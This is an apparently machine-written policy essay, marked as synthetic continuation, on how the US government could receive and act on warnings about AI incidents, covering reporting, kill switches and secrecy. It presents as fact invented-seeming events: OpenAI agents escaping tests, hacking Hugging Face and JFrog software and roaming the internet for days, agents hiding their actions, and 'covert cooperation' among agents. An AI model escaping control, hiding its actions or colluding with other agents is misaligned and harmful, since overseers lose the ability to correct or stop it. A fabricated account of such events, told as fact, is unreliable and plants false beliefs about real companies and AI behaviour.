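Protecting people who report problems is easier to defend than rewarding them. If the reward depends on severity, an engineer who spots a small problem has a reason to wait until it becomes a large one. Rewards also need a source of funding. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of what it collects in large cases, but an AI near-miss may produce no fine to share. A fixed payment for prompt and accurate reports would remove the reason to wait, but it would still need funding.

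Labs would object that an employee may see only part of an incident and reveal trade secrets over a misunderstanding. Reporting confidentially to the government would limit the harm from such mistakes, and the lab would be worse off if a worried employee could only go to a newspaper.

### What the government could do with a warning

Officials had at least one general warning before the summer. In May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, METR published a report on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to hide what they had done. It's unclear whether any official acted on it.

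An urgent warning about a specific incident would be easier to act on, but only if someone had the staff and legal power to respond. Searches up to 6 December 2026 found no figures for how many people at CISA, the FBI or CAISSI could work on AI warnings, so the table is a better guide to legal powers than to staffing.

| Response | Who could lead it | Power | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert likely victims | CISA or the FBI | Both can contact companies; CISA can also subpoena internet providers to identify owners of some vulnerable infrastructure systems | A known desk for AI warnings |
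| Get flaws patched | CISA | Can order civilian federal agencies to act, but can only advise most private companies | Control over the software's maker, who has to write the patch |
| Pause a test or withdraw a model | The Force can ask | No clear power to order a pause to internal tests found | Staff who could check that the lab had paused |
| Prepare for a biological threat | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Can alert doctors and public health laboratories | A known route from an AI lab to the CDC |
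| Prepare for loss of control over a model | None found | None found | A plan and an agency to run it |

Alerting victims is the most developed of these, because CISA and the FBI already do it for ordinary cyberattacks. But CISA lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025, and a warning about hundreds of agents could involve many victims at once.

The government could also use a victim's report to find the lab responsible. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised what its agents had done. If an official had then asked every frontier lab to search its logs for traffic to Hugging Face, OpenAI might have made the connection several days before 20 July. This may be the easiest improvement to make, since it would need little more than an up-to-date list of phone numbers and a promise from the labs to answer.

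Patching depends more on the private sector. When the OpenAI agents exploited a flaw in JFrog's software, only JFrog could fix the product, and its customers then had to install the fix. CISA can tell them it's urgent. The FBI can sometimes do more. In 2021 it got a court's permission to delete hackers' code from hundreds of privately owned servers. But the operation took time to arrange and didn't fix the flaw that had let the hackers in.

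A pause would often be the most useful response, but it's the one the government has the least power to bring about. Labs do sometimes pause on their own. After the break-in, OpenAI halted some work and delayed the release of its Astra model, according to Axios. But on 27 June its staff had looked at a suspicious alert and let the test continue. An official who heard about that alert could have asked OpenAI to stop the test, but OpenAI could have refused.

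The government has some power to act, since it forced Anthropic to take two released models offline in June. It's unclear whether the same pressure would work on a model that a lab uses only internally. The GovAI paper recommends that policymakers monitor high-stakes AI research experiments and build the option to shut them down if necessary. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website, makes a similar case and notes that OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days. A power to shut down tests would have had no effect during those four days unless someone had noticed the agents.

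For slower preparation, the Institute for Progress paper *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* names the government bodies that should invest more. For cybersecurity, it lists the NSA, CISA, the National Cyber Director's office and CAISI, which it calls by an older name. For biosecurity, it lists Congress, the CDC and the White House science office. The list is useful for budgeting, but someone would still have to decide which of the four cyber agencies acts first in an emergency.

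### A last-resort defence

Wasinger and Yang think the Force should prepare for AI incidents that threaten human extinction. Their proposed defence starts with an early-warning system that combines mandatory reports, independent monitoring and intelligence from infrastructure operators. The government would have its own technical experts so that it didn't have to rely on assurances from the industry.

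The second part is an emergency shutdown. The government could order a data centre to stop dangerous computing if an independently verified, imminent threat left no safer alternative. Operators would have to be able to shut down their own systems, because backup generators could keep a data centre running after it was cut off from the grid. The chips would also have features that let them be disabled remotely. The third part would isolate dangerous AI operations abroad from American networks and set up emergency protocols among allies and a crisis channel to Beijing.

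The plan acknowledges that a government could abuse these powers. Its safeguards include narrow targeting, independent authorisation, later review by courts and Congress, and automatic expiry. It also calls on Congress to prevent the international firewall from being used for censorship.

The harder problem is getting enough evidence in time. Wasinger and Yang expect a real threat to unfold in hours and want independent verification before a shutdown. Yet nobody identified OpenAI's agents until about a week after the attack on Hugging Face began. The government would have to accept weaker evidence than the proposal suggests, or act too late. A remote off switch in every advanced chip would also attract hackers, including AI agents.

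Even so, the proposal is right that the legal powers and the drills have to exist before the emergency. The two authors don't expect the Force to build the system in 120 days, but they think it could outline it and propose legislation. A sensible first step would be to practise with smaller incidents, where a mistaken shutdown would set a lab back a few days.

### Who falls outside the plan

Even with all these powers, a government would receive warnings only from those who report. If the protocol covers only the companies that signed the accord, it will leave out Microsoft and Amazon. Both could join if invited, since they already deal with the government on security and have large teams for it.

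Developers of open-weight models could warn officials about dangerous capabilities before releasing the weights, but they usually couldn't report misuse afterwards because they have no logs of what a downloaded model does on other people's computers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that University of Toronto researchers demonstrated in June that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, the first report would probably come from a victim.

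Foreign labs have little reason to warn a task force chaired by the head of American intelligence. A Chinese company such as DeepSeek might also need its own government's permission to do so. US officials could ask allied governments to pass on warnings, and the GovAI paper calls for international incident-sharing. But at first, the US would probably learn about most foreign incidents from victims, spies or the news.

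The largest group is businesses that run agents built on somebody else's model. Suppose a bank's agent sends customers' records to the wrong company. The bank has the logs and knows what it told the agent to do, while the lab may see only part of the activity or none of it. A plan that covers only labs would not require the bank to report the incident, even though the bank knows the most about it.

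In a memo for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab responding to New York's RAISE Act, Matias and Zhang say they want incident reporting to cover everyone involved in deploying a model. They argue that thresholds based on computing power can't account for agents, whose risk depends more on their autonomy, the tools they can use and the environments they operate in. They write that half of the agents people download are designed for unconstrained environments. They also want infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, since a small business won't have a team for it.

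The best reply is that a narrow scheme would be quicker to start. Six companies can agree on a form and exchange phone numbers in a few meetings. A rule for every business with an AI agent would need definitions, exemptions and probably an act of Congress. The frontier labs also have the most capable models, so the first very dangerous incident may well happen at one of them. Starting with six companies would also let the duty officer learn which reports are useful before thousands arrive.

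That argument is fairly convincing for compulsory reports, but it would be stronger if the narrow scheme had started. After seven weeks, the Force had published nothing. The argument also doesn't justify turning away people who want to report. Michael could begin by requiring the frontier labs to report and open a simple public form for everyone else, as California already has.

### What secrecy would cost

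If warnings stay inside the government, other labs may not learn that they have the same problem. OpenAI's public announcement prompted Anthropic's search this summer, and Meta also disclosed in the following weeks that its models had hacked real systems during tests, Axios reports. If OpenAI had told only the government, those discoveries would have depended on an official asking the other labs about the problem.

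Labs have their own channel, the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement. But the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that the details of how companies use it are unclear. A business that runs agents also may not be part of the agreement. GovAI identifies a similar gap in Europe, where the rules don't require developers to routinely share lessons from incidents with the rest of the industry.

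The public would lose useful information too. Researchers use incident reports to discover new risks and test whether safeguards work, and insurers can use them to estimate what to charge, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Voters would also struggle to judge whether the companies were keeping their promises or whether the Force was acting on the warnings.

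Researchers sometimes need more than a short published account of an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that existing public incident databases are voluntary and usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down as it works. This material can help explain why an agent misbehaved, but it may also contain customers' data or instructions for an attack. Vetted researchers could study it under confidentiality rules, while everyone else could read a summary.

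There are good reasons to keep a new warning secret for a while. Publicity could help attackers exploit an unpatched flaw, alert a thief whom the FBI is watching, or embarrass a victim who did nothing wrong. Labs may also be more candid in private. But most of these reasons weaken once the lab has fixed the problem and the victims know about it.

The administration may still prefer permanent secrecy. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the administration had already chosen it for its framework for evaluating frontier models. But the government handles ordinary software flaws more openly. CISA publishes a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be using, without naming the victims, so that everyone else can patch them.

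The early-warning protocol could follow that example, with a private alert to other labs within a day or two and a public summary later. The summary needs a deadline, or it may never appear. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, generally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Ninety days would be a reasonable starting point for AI incidents too, with extensions if the danger hasn't passed.
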